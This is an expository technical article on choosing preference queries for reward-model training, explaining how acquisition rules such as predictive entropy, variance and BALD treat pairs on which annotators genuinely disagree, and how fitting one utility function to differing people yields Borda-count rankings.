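# Annotator disagreement mistaken for reducible uncertainty when choosing preference queries

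## How a learner decides which comparisons to ask people

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from the choices they make. Usually, the system shows a person two options, such as two chatbot answers or two clips of a simulated robot attempting a backflip, and asks which is better. From many such comparisons, it learns a utility function, which gives every option a score, including options that nobody has compared. Developers then use the scores as a training target. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the learned utility function is called a reward model, and developers further train a language model to produce answers that score highly.

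Collecting answers from annotators, the people who answer the comparisons, takes money and time, so researchers have put considerable work into choosing which comparisons to ask about. The usual advice is to ask about the pairs on which the system is most uncertain. This is sensible when more answers would resolve the uncertainty, but they won't if a pair looks uncertain because annotators want different things.

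### From choices to scores

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set the pattern that most later work follows. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip. The researchers preferred comparisons to numerical grades because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and just as useful for learning.

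Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two options, and the expression on the right is the logistic function of the gap between them. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2.2 gives about 90%, and a gap of 4.4 gives nearly 99%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo points predicting how often one beats the other. Because the predictions depend only on the gap, adding ten points to every score changes none of them. Comparisons therefore can never reveal an absolute level of utility, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

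Fitting the model means finding the scores that make people's choices most probable. Suppose 200 people compare a brief answer with a long one. If 180 choose the brief answer, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is 2.2, which yields a probability of 90%. If 100 choose it, the best-fitting gap is zero. In real systems, a single neural network scores every option, so the fit on one pair is a compromise with the fit on all the others. This network is often a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number.

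The gap of 2.2 could mean that one person, asked repeatedly, picks the brief answer nine times in ten, or that nine people in ten always pick it and the tenth never does. The formula has no term for who answered. Liu and colleagues state the underlying assumption that all annotators share one preference mechanism, so the same probabilities hold whoever supplies the label. Confusing the two readings may do little harm at 90%, since the brief answer wins either way, but it matters much more at 50%.

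### Rationing the questions

In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, a contractor needed three to five seconds per comparison, and a whole task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Comparing text takes longer. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions, where one answer drew on stored personal information and the other did not. The study paid 14 dollars an hour for a task of roughly half an hour and collected 821 usable judgments from 87 people, or a little over nine each. That is about 75 cents per judgment, though the half hour also included setting up a personal profile, so the comparisons alone would have cost less. Only the users themselves could supply these labels, because nobody else could say which answer suited them.

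A thousand video clips make 499,500 possible comparisons. The system would learn almost nothing from many of them, because the current scores already predict the answer with near certainty.

In active learning, the system picks its own questions. It fits a utility function to the answers so far, then scores each pair in a pool of unanswered pairs by how useful an answer would be. The selection rule that produces these scores is called an acquisition function. Annotators compare the highest-scoring pairs, their answers join the data, and the system fits the function again, until the budget runs out. The active-learning baselines in *CoAct* (2026), a paper on language models, follow the same procedure. They draw a batch from the unlabelled pool, select a fixed number of items for labelling, train, and repeat.

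A bad selection rule does more harm than just wasting queries, because the system refits on the data the rule picked. If the rule tends to pick an unusual kind of pair, the data come to consist of that kind of pair, and the next round starts from a model fitted to them.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the main idea behind choosing comparisons as quickly reducing the part of the uncertainty that data can reduce. A system with a single fitted utility function is poorly suited to this. It can estimate a 50% chance that a person will prefer one option in a pair, but it gives no indication of how much evidence supports that estimate.

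### Many plausible utility functions at once

The remedy is to keep a probability distribution over many candidate utility functions, which records how plausible each one is. The system starts with a Bayesian prior, which gives every candidate a weight before any answers arrive. After each answer, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the answer, then rescales the weights so they add up to one. The updated distribution, called the posterior, gives more weight to candidates that predicted the answers well. Little remains to learn about the utility function once the posterior is concentrated on a few nearly identical candidates, but a lot remains while it is spread over candidates that rank the options differently.

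Nobody can compute this exactly for a large neural network. The usual approximation is an ensemble of several networks, trained separately so that they end up somewhat different, with each treated as one draw from the posterior. Christiano and colleagues trained each member on a different random resample of the collected comparisons. To choose the next questions, they had every member predict the answers to many candidate pairs, then sent out the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some of their tasks it made performance worse. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) note in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that computing demands also often limit ensembles to ten members or fewer.

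Variation among the predictions of even a small ensemble gives some indication of where the ensemble is wrong. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) trained five preference models and sorted new comparisons by how much the models' predictions varied. The ensemble was right on 92.0% of comparisons in the tenth with the least variation and 59.4% in the tenth with the most. Variation was only a moderate detector of individual errors, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels came from a synthetic oracle, a program that stood in for annotators and gave one definite answer per pair, so the result cannot show how an ensemble behaves on pairs where people disagree.

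In the active-learning literature, "disagreement" means disagreement between plausible models, as in the name of the selection rule BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement). This is different from disagreement between people, and a system can have a lot of either one without the other.

### Two ways to stand at fifty-fifty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more labels of the same kind would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in answers that remains however many labels of that kind anyone collects. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Somebody who knows no Swahili will give even odds in both cases. They can look the word up in a dictionary, but no amount of study will help them predict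 a fair toss.

A model can rate two comparisons at 50% for different reasons. It has no data on the first pair or anything similar. The second pair is the brief answer against the long one, on which 200 people have already split 100 to 100. One more vote would change the first prediction much more than the second. If every split of opinion from 0% to 100% is equally plausible before anyone answers, one vote for an answer in the first pair raises the predicted chance that the next person will choose it from 50% to 67%. In the second pair, one more vote for the brief answer raises its chance from 50% to 50.2%.

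Osband and colleagues test whether a network is uncertain because an item is ambiguous or because the network lacks training. Their example is a drawing that people might label "rabbit" or "duck". A network that predicts one label at a time gives 50% in both cases, so that prediction can't distinguish them. They instead have the network predict two people's labels for the same drawing jointly. Learning the first person's label doesn't change the prediction for the second if the drawing is ambiguous, but it does if the network lacks training, in the extreme case shifting the prediction to certainty.

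The division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on both the pair and the information the model is given. Suppose the 200 people are 100 experts and 100 beginners, and that 90% of the experts choose the brief answer while 90% of the beginners choose the long one. If nobody records which group each annotator belongs to, the prediction will still be 50% after ten thousand labels, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the model receives each annotator's group along with the answer, it can learn to predict a 90% chance that an expert will choose the brief answer and a 10% chance that a beginner will. The uncertainty about the next answer then drops from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences within each group, and stays until somebody records something else that explains them.

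Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are "context-dependent". They add that extra information about each case usually lowers the aleatoric part and raises the epistemic part, because a richer model needs more data to fit. A system that distinguishes experts from beginners, for example, must also learn what each group prefers on every other pair. *JUCAL* (2026) recommends collecting more labels where epistemic uncertainty dominates, and suggests that measuring more about each case may be more useful where aleatoric uncertainty dominates. For the split pair, finding out who the annotators are could reduce uncertainty that a 201st anonymous vote could not.

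In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers use these two terms for several distinct quantities. On their account, how much uncertainty is reducible depends on the loss function, the learning method and the policy for gathering data, and the popular formulas only estimate it, sometimes badly. The dependence on data gathering matters here because the definitions above rely on the phrase "of the same kind." For comparisons, a label of the same kind is one more answer of the sort the system already collects, with the same things recorded about it. With that specified, the two terms are clear enough to use.

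### Why answers to the same question differ

A 100-to-100 split can arise in more than one way, and the fitted gap is zero in every case.

Annotators sometimes click the wrong button or stop paying attention, even when one option is far better. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer is random. Under that assumption, the predicted probability that an annotator will choose an option can't exceed 95%, however much better that option is.

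Other answers reflect one person's indecision. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants came back after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The samples are small, and a move to "about the same" counted as a change, so not every change was a reversal. Even so, preferences this unstable are a weak basis for a score. Screening out a few unreliable annotators would probably not fix this. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how much each participant's judgments varied within a theme, relative to a random baseline for that participant. Participants ranged continuously from steady to unsteady, with no separate cluster of bad annotators to remove.

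Annotators also disagree because their preferences differ in stable ways. An expert who prefers the brief answer today will still prefer it next week, and a beginner who prefers the long one will still prefer that. A pair that divides annotators for this reason is a contested pair. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement and fewer than a quarter of those cases were pure annotation error. The remaining cases include indecision and ambiguous questions as well as contested pairs, so the analysis doesn't show how many pairs are contested, but it does make it hard to dismiss disagreement as carelessness. Disagreement is invisible in major public datasets, which keep only one annotator's label or a single consensus label for each pair.

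Asking the same people twice can separate stable differences from the rest. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) gives the exact relation. Take the chance that two different annotators disagree on a pair, and subtract the chance that one annotator, asked twice, gives two different answers. What is left equals half the variance, across annotators, of their average answer, with the two possible answers coded as +1 and −1. Here is the arithmetic for three populations that would all split 100 to 100:

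| Population | Two people disagree | One person, asked twice, differs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is undecided and picks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Two camps, each choosing its favourite 90% of the time | 50% | 18% | 32 points |
| Two camps that never waver | 50% | 0% | 50 points |

A dataset with one answer per person can't distinguish the three rows, because it supplies only the column in which they are the same. When questions are repeated, people may remember their earlier answers, which makes them look more consistent than they are. The calculation also picks up anything stable about a person, whether or not it is a preference, so an annotator who misreads the instructions in the same way every time counts as a stable difference.

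Statistical models of annotators often leave out the differences in preference that make a pair contested. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, a stable tendency of the annotator, and noise from the occasion. The annotator's tendency is one number per person, which suits a harsh grader or somebody who favours whichever option appears first. It doesn't suit a taste for brevity, which can lead the same person to choose option A in one pair and option B in the next. A common extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu and colleagues describe, multiplies the score gap between two options by a reliability figure for each annotator. With a gap of 2.2, the standard model predicts a 90% chance that a person picks the higher-scoring option, and a reliability of 0.5 lowers that to 75%. As long as reliability is positive, the model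 predicts that everybody favours the same option, so it can represent slips and indecision but not two careful people who want opposite things.

### The suspected mistake

Suppose a system fits one utility function to everybody's answers and then asks about the pairs on which it is least certain. For one pair, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer the brief answer to the long one. If the selection rule treats a prediction near 50% as a sign of missing data, the system asks about the pair again. The next answer is equally likely to go either way, so the prediction stays near 50% and the pair stays near the top of the list. If labelled pairs are removed from the pool, the rule selects another pair with a brief answer and a long one. Meanwhile, the system doesn't ask about pairs that a handful of answers would have settled. Some rules in current use may have this problem. One of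 the baselines in *CoAct* selects the pairs with the least certain predicted preference, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that another popular criterion, the average entropy of an ensemble's predictions, measures the randomness of people's answers rather than the system's lack of knowledge. A rule based on how much plausible utility functions differ in their predictions should avoid the problem, because with enough data they should all predict 50%. This assumes, however, that a single utility function can predict 50% for the contested pair and still fit people's other answers.

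## What each selection rule does with a pair on which people split

Suppose for now that the model learns a separate answer rate for every pair, and that nothing it learns about one pair limits what it can predict for another. No practical system works this way, but the assumption helps separate queries wasted because of the selection rule from those wasted because of the preference model. If a rule keeps returning to contested pairs even under this assumption, the rule is the cause, and a better model of preferences won't fix it.

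### Four ways to score a pair

Let p be the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers option A. The model doesn't know p, so it keeps a posterior over the possible values. In the formulas below, E[...] is an average over that posterior, which makes E[p] the model's prediction for the next answer. The entropy of a two-way answer, in bits, is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 90%, and zero when the answer is certain.

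| Selection rule | Score of a pair |
|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | h(E[p]) |
| Variance | E[p²] − E[p]² |
| BALD | h(E[p]) − E[h(p)] |
| Zero-one measure | E[max(p, 1 − p)] − max(E[p], 1 − E[p]) |

Predictive entropy depends only on the prediction. With two options, it ranks pairs by how close the prediction is to 50%, so it is the same rule as the *CoAct* baseline that selects the least certain preference. Variance measures how spread out the plausible values of p are, and the ensemble method of Christiano and colleagues is a version of it. BALD is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy that would remain if p were known. The zero-one measure is the expected accuracy of predicting the next answer if p were known, minus the expected accuracy now.

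If a model puts equal weight on two values of p for a pair, 90% and 10%, it predicts 50%. Predictive entropy is then 1 bit, variance is 0.16, BALD is 0.53 bits and the zero-one measure is 0.4. If the model instead puts all its weight on p = 50%, predictive entropy is still 1 bit, but the other three scores are zero.

### Why BALD subtracts the second term

BALD comes from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. Their aim was to shrink the uncertainty about the model's parameters, θ, as quickly as possible. The natural score for a question is then the entropy of θ now, minus the entropy expected after the answer y arrives:

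H[θ] − E[H[θ | y]]

This is awkward to compute. The system would have to update its posterior once for each possible answer to each candidate question, or 2,000 times for 1,000 pairs. The entropy of a large set of parameters is also hard to estimate, and for some models it isn't well defined.

A short piece of algebra avoids both problems. The joint entropy of θ and y is the same whichever comes first, so

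H[θ] + E[H[y | θ]] = H[y] + E[H[θ | y]]

Moving one term across each way gives

H[θ] − E[H[θ | y]] = H[y] − E[H[y | θ]]

The left side is the expected information about the parameters. The right side is the formula in the table, which needs only the current posterior and the entropies of two-way answers. The two sides agree for the pair with two plausible values. Before the answer, the model has 1 bit of uncertainty about which value is right. An answer of "A" moves the weights from 50–50 to 90–10, which leaves 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits, the same as the formula gives.

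Maximum entropy sampling, which selects questions by predictive entropy, drops the second term on the right. Houlsby and colleagues explain that other researchers proposed it for problems where every measurement is equally noisy. In those problems the second term is the same for every question, so dropping it doesn't change which question is chosen. Answers to comparisons are not equally noisy, since even someone who knew p exactly would find a 50–50 pair harder to predict than a 90–10 pair. Maximum entropy sampling ignores this difference, so it can't separate the model's uncertainty about p from noise in the answers, and it keeps choosing the noisiest questions.

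To show this, Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial classification problem with a block of noisy points on the boundary between the two classes. Maximum entropy sampling did poorly on it, while BALD did well. On a checkerboard problem with no noise, the two rules were equivalent. They also performed about equally on many of the real datasets, which the researchers took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. The study's three preference datasets provide little evidence about human disagreement, because the researchers made them by converting numerical data into comparisons.

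Query by committee, a popular older method, failed on the noisy block for a related reason. It draws several plausible models, has each vote for an answer, and picks the question with the most evenly divided vote. Suppose half the models predict 51% for option A and the other half 49%. The vote is tied, so the pair goes to the top of the list, even though every model predicts a nearly even split among people. BALD gives this pair 0.0003 bits. A committee that counts votes and discards the probabilities behind them can therefore select contested pairs, even though it appears to measure reducible uncertainty.

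### A hundred labels on each pair

The usual way to represent a belief about a rate is a Beta distribution. Beta(*a*, *b*) has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*) and carries about as much evidence as *a* votes for option A and *b* votes for option B. The comparison here uses three pairs: a contested pair with posterior Beta(50, 50), a lopsided pair with posterior Beta(90, 10), and a pair that nobody has answered, for which every value of *p* is equally plausible. The first two posteriors are each worth 100 labels.

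| Pair | Predictive entropy (bits) | Variance | BALD (bits) | Zero-one measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers yet | 1.00 | 0.083 | 0.279 | 0.250 |
| 100 labels, mean 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.0025 | 0.0072 | 0.040 |
| 100 labels, mean 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.0009 | 0.0071 | almost 0 |

Predictive entropy is the same for the contested pair, which has a hundred labels, as for the pair nobody has answered. This is the mistake described at the end of the previous section, and it occurs here even though the model can learn that people are split.

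BALD scores the unanswered pair 39 times higher than the contested one, and it scores the contested and lopsided pairs almost the same. A two-way answer can carry at most one bit, as *Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes. The next vote on the contested or the lopsided pair, both already well studied, would provide less than 1% of that.

It may seem odd that the even split doesn't raise BALD's score. For a narrow posterior with mean m, BALD is approximately

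variance / (2m(1 − m))

in nats, the natural-logarithm unit, which equals 1.44 bits. After n labels, the variance is about m(1 − m)/n. The factor m(1 − m) cancels, leaving 1/(2n) nats whatever the split. With n = 100, that is 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits.

The same thing shows up in how far each vote moves the prediction. On the contested pair, the next vote is as hard to predict as a vote can be, but it shifts the prediction by only half a percentage point either way. On the lopsided pair, nine votes in ten go the expected way and move the prediction from 90.0% to 90.1%, while the tenth moves it to 89.1%. On average, the model learns about the same amount from a vote on either pair.

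Variance has no such cancellation. It scores the contested pair 2.8 times as high as the lopsided one, only because 0.5 × 0.5 is 2.8 times 0.9 × 0.1. But it scores the unanswered pair 34 times higher than the contested one, so a system using variance still queries the unanswered pair next.

The zero-one measure favors contested pairs more strongly. After 100 labels, the posterior probability that most people prefer option B on the lopsided pair is about 3 in a billion billion, but on the contested pair it is still unclear which option most people prefer.

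### How quickly each score falls

As the number of labels n on an evenly split pair grows, predictive entropy stays at 1 bit. Variance and BALD fall in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as many labels reduce the score to a tenth. The zero-one measure falls in proportion to 1/√n, so the same reduction takes a hundred times as many labels.

When choosing between the contested pair and a 90–10 pair whose posterior is worth only ten labels, a system using BALD would switch to the 90–10 pair once the contested pair had about 12 labels. A system using variance would switch at about 30 labels, one using the zero-one measure would switch at about four million, and one using predictive entropy would never switch.

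The figure of four million holds only if the split is exactly even. If the posterior mean is 55%, the zero-one measure is 0.008 after 100 labels, 0.0004 after 400 and less than 0.00001 after 1,000, because by then the winner is clear. Predictive entropy at 55% is still 0.99 bits, and more labels won't reduce it.

In a flexible model, predictive entropy and vote-counting committees keep selecting contested pairs. The zero-one measure does so as long as it is unclear which response the majority prefers. Variance moderately favours these pairs. BALD, computed exactly, doesn't favour them once the model has a reasonable number of labels.

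### When extra votes on a split pair are well spent

Time spent on contested pairs, treated above as waste, is sometimes useful. A developer may want to know how the public divides on a question, for example to decide whether a chatbot should have one default style or let users choose. The developer then needs to measure the split itself, and an even split takes more votes to measure than a lopsided one.

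With n labels on a pair, the observed vote share has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share. One more label reduces this error by about p(1 − p)/n². When a budget of N labels is split across several pairs, the total squared error is lowest when this reduction is the same for every pair, since otherwise moving a label from one pair to another would help. So n should be proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which survey statisticians call Neyman allocation. A 50–50 pair should get about 1.67 times as many labels as a 90–10 pair (0.5/0.3).

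Here is how each rule would divide 1,000 labels between two such pairs, if the system starts from nothing and always asks about the pair with the higher score:

| Allocation | Labels on the 50–50 pair | Labels on the 90–10 pair | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy or zero-one measure | about 995 | about 5 | about 0.018 |
| Variance | 735 | 265 | 0.00068 |
| BALD | 500 | 500 | 0.00068 |
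| Best possible | 625 | 375 | 0.00064 |

For this purpose, BALD gives the contested pair too few labels and the variance rule gives it too many. Both end up about 6% above the minimum. The variance rule overshoots because it ranks pairs by how uncertain they are rather than by how much the next label would reduce that uncertainty. Ranking by that reduction would give exactly the best allocation.

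The counter-case therefore justifies only a modest number of extra labels on contested pairs. It doesn't justify using predictive entropy, which measures the contested pair very precisely but the other pair hardly at all, making the total error more than 20 times the minimum.

The answer also depends on how one measures error. Under log loss, a forecaster's loss is −log of the probability it gave to the answer that occurred. Estimating p from n labels adds an expected loss of about 1/(2n) nats, whatever the split. The best allocation therefore gives every pair the same number of labels, which is what BALD produces. Reward models usually train on log loss, so there is a decent argument for ignoring the split when choosing their queries, as long as the developer cares equally about predicting every pair.

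### Does BALD measure epistemic uncertainty?

Several researchers now dispute, for different reasons, the common description of BALD as isolating epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric uncertainty. *BALD-SAM* (2026), a paper on interactive image segmentation, describes BALD this way, with epistemic uncertainty as the part that a new label can reduce.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that BALD's formula measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. Their main example is a pair that nobody has answered. The model has no data on the pair, so one would expect all of its uncertainty to be epistemic. Under the formula, only 0.28 of the 1 bit is epistemic and the other 0.72 is aleatoric. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit only when the model is certain that everyone would give the same answer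 but assigns equal probability to each answer, although that certainty is already substantial information about the pair.

They also object that the score changes when a belief keeps its width but moves away from 50%. The BALD formula gives 0.039 bits for a belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and 0.043 bits for one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85, though the paper reports the second figure as 0.08. The change comes from the same division by 2m(1 − m), which looks like a defect in a measure of ignorance but is the reason that BALD doesn't favour contested pairs when it is used to choose questions.

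*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* questions whether BALD measures reducible uncertainty. If it did, it should match how far the entropy of the model's prediction would fall after unlimited data. Bickford Smith and colleagues tested this on a simulated fair coin, which is equivalent here to a pair on which people split evenly. They fitted a Beta model to 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tosses, with 50 repeats, and compared BALD with the true long-run change in entropy.

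With little data the match was poor. After one toss, a model that started from a uniform prior predicts a 67% chance of the same result again, with an entropy of 0.92 bits. BALD is 0.20 bits, so the expected eventual entropy is about 0.72 bits. But the coin is fair, so with more tosses the prediction returns to 50% and the entropy rises to 1 bit. BALD can only average over the coins that are plausible under the model's posterior, and most of those are more predictable than this one. The error shrinks with more tosses and is tiny after 100.

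In this experiment, BALD came closer to estimating how much the next toss alone would teach the model about its parameters. The researchers suggest that this explains why choosing questions by BALD led to better predictions in their active-learning results, even though predictive entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction in the set-ups they studied. When a system picks its next question, what it will learn from the next answer matters much more than what it might learn from answers far in the future.

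The consequence for contested pairs is fairly mild. BALD will overrate a contested pair during the first few labels, because the model doesn't yet have enough data to show that people are split. This is unavoidable, since detecting a split requires asking a few people. Whether the score should be called "epistemic" has little bearing on whether BALD stops selecting the pair afterwards.

### Choosing the measure by the loss

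Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, think it is a mistake to search for one correct measure. They start with a loss function and define epistemic uncertainty as the model's expected reduction in loss from being given p before it predicts. With log loss, this definition gives BALD. With the Brier loss, which squares the gap between prediction and outcome, it gives the variance, up to a constant factor. With a loss that counts only wrong guesses, it gives the zero-one measure. Three of the four rules in the table therefore apply the same definition to different loss functions. The fourth, predictive entropy, is the total expected log loss, including the part that no amount of knowledge would remove.

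They then compared the three measures as selection rules for labelling images, including handwritten digits and medical images. The networks started with a few hundred labels and received more over 50 rounds, and the researchers measured the share of images they misclassified. The zero-one measure needed the fewest labels. The researchers' explanation is that an image is worth labelling when plausible models disagree about its most likely class. If the models all predict the same class and differ only in confidence, the label won't change the classification.

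That explanation seems sound for digits, where nearly every image has one right answer and doubt about the winner usually means missing data. Carrying the result over to preferences would be risky, because on an evenly split pair the doubt about the winner lasts, and the zero-one measure is the slowest of the three to fall. A high score also doesn't mean that the next answer will help. A pair with posterior Beta(51, 49) scores 0.03, yet one more vote can't change the predicted winner, because even a vote against option A leaves it at 51 out of 101.

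*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) centres on the difference between having an error and being able to reduce it. The paper confirms that for an exact Bayesian model, BALD equals the expected excess log loss on an item and variance equals the expected excess squared loss. It also shows that when choosing a single label, BALD is the best score if the goal is information about the parameters, but if the goal is a more accurate model after retraining, the best score is the expected fall in error across all items, including those not queried.

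To find out how much this matters, they used image collections in which several people had labelled each picture. They treated the spread of human answers as the true p, which let them calculate the model's actual excess error on each picture, a perfect measure of its reducible error, and select labels by that. On the first group of collections, covering subjects such as plankton and tree species, this did no better than choosing at random. The median change in the accuracy measure was −0.2% when the networks trained on the full spread of answers and −4.0% when they trained on one label per picture. On a set of faces labelled with guesses of age, it beat random choice by 2.8% and 7.5%. In both cases, ordinary scores such as predictive entropy generally picked better labels than the perfect measure did.

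This suggests that separating the two kinds of uncertainty more cleanly may not be enough to fix query selection. It also complicates the case against predictive entropy, which performed fairly well on pictures that people label differently. One possible reason is that the two kinds of uncertainty often occur together. On a set of 10,000 photographs with about fifty human labels each, Paplhám and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between how much people disagreed about a picture and how much avoidable error the model made on it. When the two are correlated like this, a rule that favors disagreement will often also select items the model has more to learn about. It won't do so when the model already understands the evenly split pairs well, as in the 100-label example.

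### Approximate BALD

The favourable result for BALD applies to the exact quantity, but working systems have to approximate the posterior. On a cancer dataset, Houlsby and colleagues compared the question chosen under each approximation with the best one available. The chosen question carried about 7% less information than the best under one standard approximation, and about 40% less under the Laplace approximation.

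Small ensembles can also make the opposite mistake, treating reducible uncertainty as noise in the data. Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on anything from 1% to 100% of the data, using ten-member ensembles among other methods. In three of four cases, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty was high with little data and fell as more was added. Real noise in the data can't fall this way, so the estimates must have included some reducible uncertainty. A system that relies on such estimates could skip a pair as too contested when the model had just not learned about it yet.

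BALD can also overcount information when questions are asked in batches, because it scores each question as if it were the only one. Most systems send out the top ten or hundred together. One answer on each of ten unanswered pairs yields 2.8 bits in total. Ten answers on a single unanswered pair yield only 1.2 bits, because each repeats part of what the others reveal, but their individual scores still add up to 2.8. The same happens with ten nearly identical pairs when the model treats them alike. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) demonstrated the effect on a set of handwritten digits with three slightly different copies of every image, where selecting the top ten by BALD did worse than selecting at random. The paper's remedy is to score the batch as a whole, which counts shared information only once. On the original digits, this reached 95% accuracy with a median of 200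 labels, against 250 for ordinary BALD.

BALD can fail badly on subjective data. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) compared three rules on GoEmotions, a dataset of online comments that people labelled by emotion. Predictive entropy and random selection both finished at about 46% accuracy in each of three runs, while BALD finished at 30%, 8% and 20%. The paper attributes BALD's poor results to batches that concentrated on rare emotions, with nothing to keep them varied. Three runs on one dataset can't establish that explanation, but they do show that BALD can do much worse than predictive entropy even though BALD has the right formula for contested items and predictive entropy doesn't.

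## What goes wrong when one utility function is fitted to people who differ

Real systems predict every answer from one set of scores rather than learning a separate answer rate for each pair, so an answer about one pair changes the predictions for many others. This lets a few thousand comparisons cover millions of pairs, but it also means that people can split in a pattern that no set of scores reproduces. When they do, the model is misspecified, and the result that BALD doesn't favour contested pairs is no longer guaranteed.

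### Averaging over whoever answered

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) write the utility of an option a as u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, meaning anything that affects an answer but isn't given to the model. This can include the annotator's identity, lapses of judgment and the labelling instruction. For example, one well-known dataset merges comparisons that people judged for helpfulness with comparisons they judged for harmlessness, and the model isn't told which criterion applied, though it may be able to infer it from the prompts.

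In any one context, the annotator picks the option with the higher utility and picks at random if the two are equal. The model sees only the average over contexts:

P(a preferred to b) = share of contexts in which u(a, z) > u(b, z), plus half the share in which they are equal

This average keeps the proportion of people who prefer each option. It loses who they were and how much they cared.

### The fitted scores follow a Borda count

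Suppose 60% of annotators are experts, who prefer a brief answer to a medium one and a medium one to a long one. The other 40% are beginners, who like the medium answer best, then the long one, then the brief one. Every annotator always chooses the answer they prefer. With unlimited comparisons, spread equally over the three pairs, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are 0.31 for medium, 0 for brief and −1.24 for long.

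| Pair | People who choose the first option | Prediction from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| Brief or medium | 60% | 42% |
| Brief or long | 60% | 78% |
| Medium or long | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong by 18 percentage points, and the first has the wrong winner. More data won't help, because no single utility function is consistent with the annotators' choices. The brief answer beats the medium and long answers by the same margin, which requires medium and long to have equal scores, yet everybody prefers medium to long.

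Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores in such cases follow the order of the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. Here the medium answer wins 70% on average (40% against brief and 100% against long), the brief answer 60% and the long answer 20%.

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, each option's predicted win rates against all the others have the same total as its actual win rates. Otherwise, changing that option's score would improve the fit. For example, the brief answer's predicted win rates of 42% and 78% add up to 120%, as do its actual win rates of 60% and 60%. An option with a higher score has higher predicted win rates against every opponent, so its actual win rates must also have a higher total. The theorem assumes that each option has its own score and that there are unlimited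 answers on pairs drawn uniformly at random.

A selection rule breaks that last assumption. If the system asks about brief against medium twice as often as about each other pair, the best-fitting scores of brief and medium are equal. Above that ratio the brief answer ranks first, and at ten times as often it leads by 0.31. Selecting queries by predictive entropy would make the system ask about this pair more often, because its predicted 42% is the closest to 50%. Either winner is defensible, since the medium answer has the best average record and the brief answer beats each rival by majority vote. But the developer hasn't chosen between these voting rules, so the choice of queries determines the winner by accident.

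Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda counts also give annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the experts falsely claimed to prefer long answers to medium ones, the medium answer's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and the experts' favourite would win.

### Comparisons don't reveal average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank options by their average utility across people when the noise that hidden context adds is independent across options and has the same distribution for each, under a mild condition on that distribution's shape. Ordinary slips may come close to meeting these conditions, but stable differences in taste usually don't, because they affect some options much more than others.

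Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 unit for each of these users and raises it by 10 units for each of the 20% who are poor. Including it raises average utility by 1.2 units, but responses that include it lose 80% of comparisons.

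The fitted ranking can be wrong even when no majority prefers the worse option. Hadfield-Menell's short talk *Preference Learning in Alignment* (2023) describes options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everybody's utility equals the option's number. From 0.8 up, half the contexts give twice the number and the other half give zero, so average utility still equals the number. But the fitted scores peak just below 0.8, because an option just under that point wins about 90% of its comparisons and one just above it wins about 45%. A comparison records only which option won, so the doubled utilities do little to raise an option's score, and the fitted function gives lower scores to options that people disagree about.

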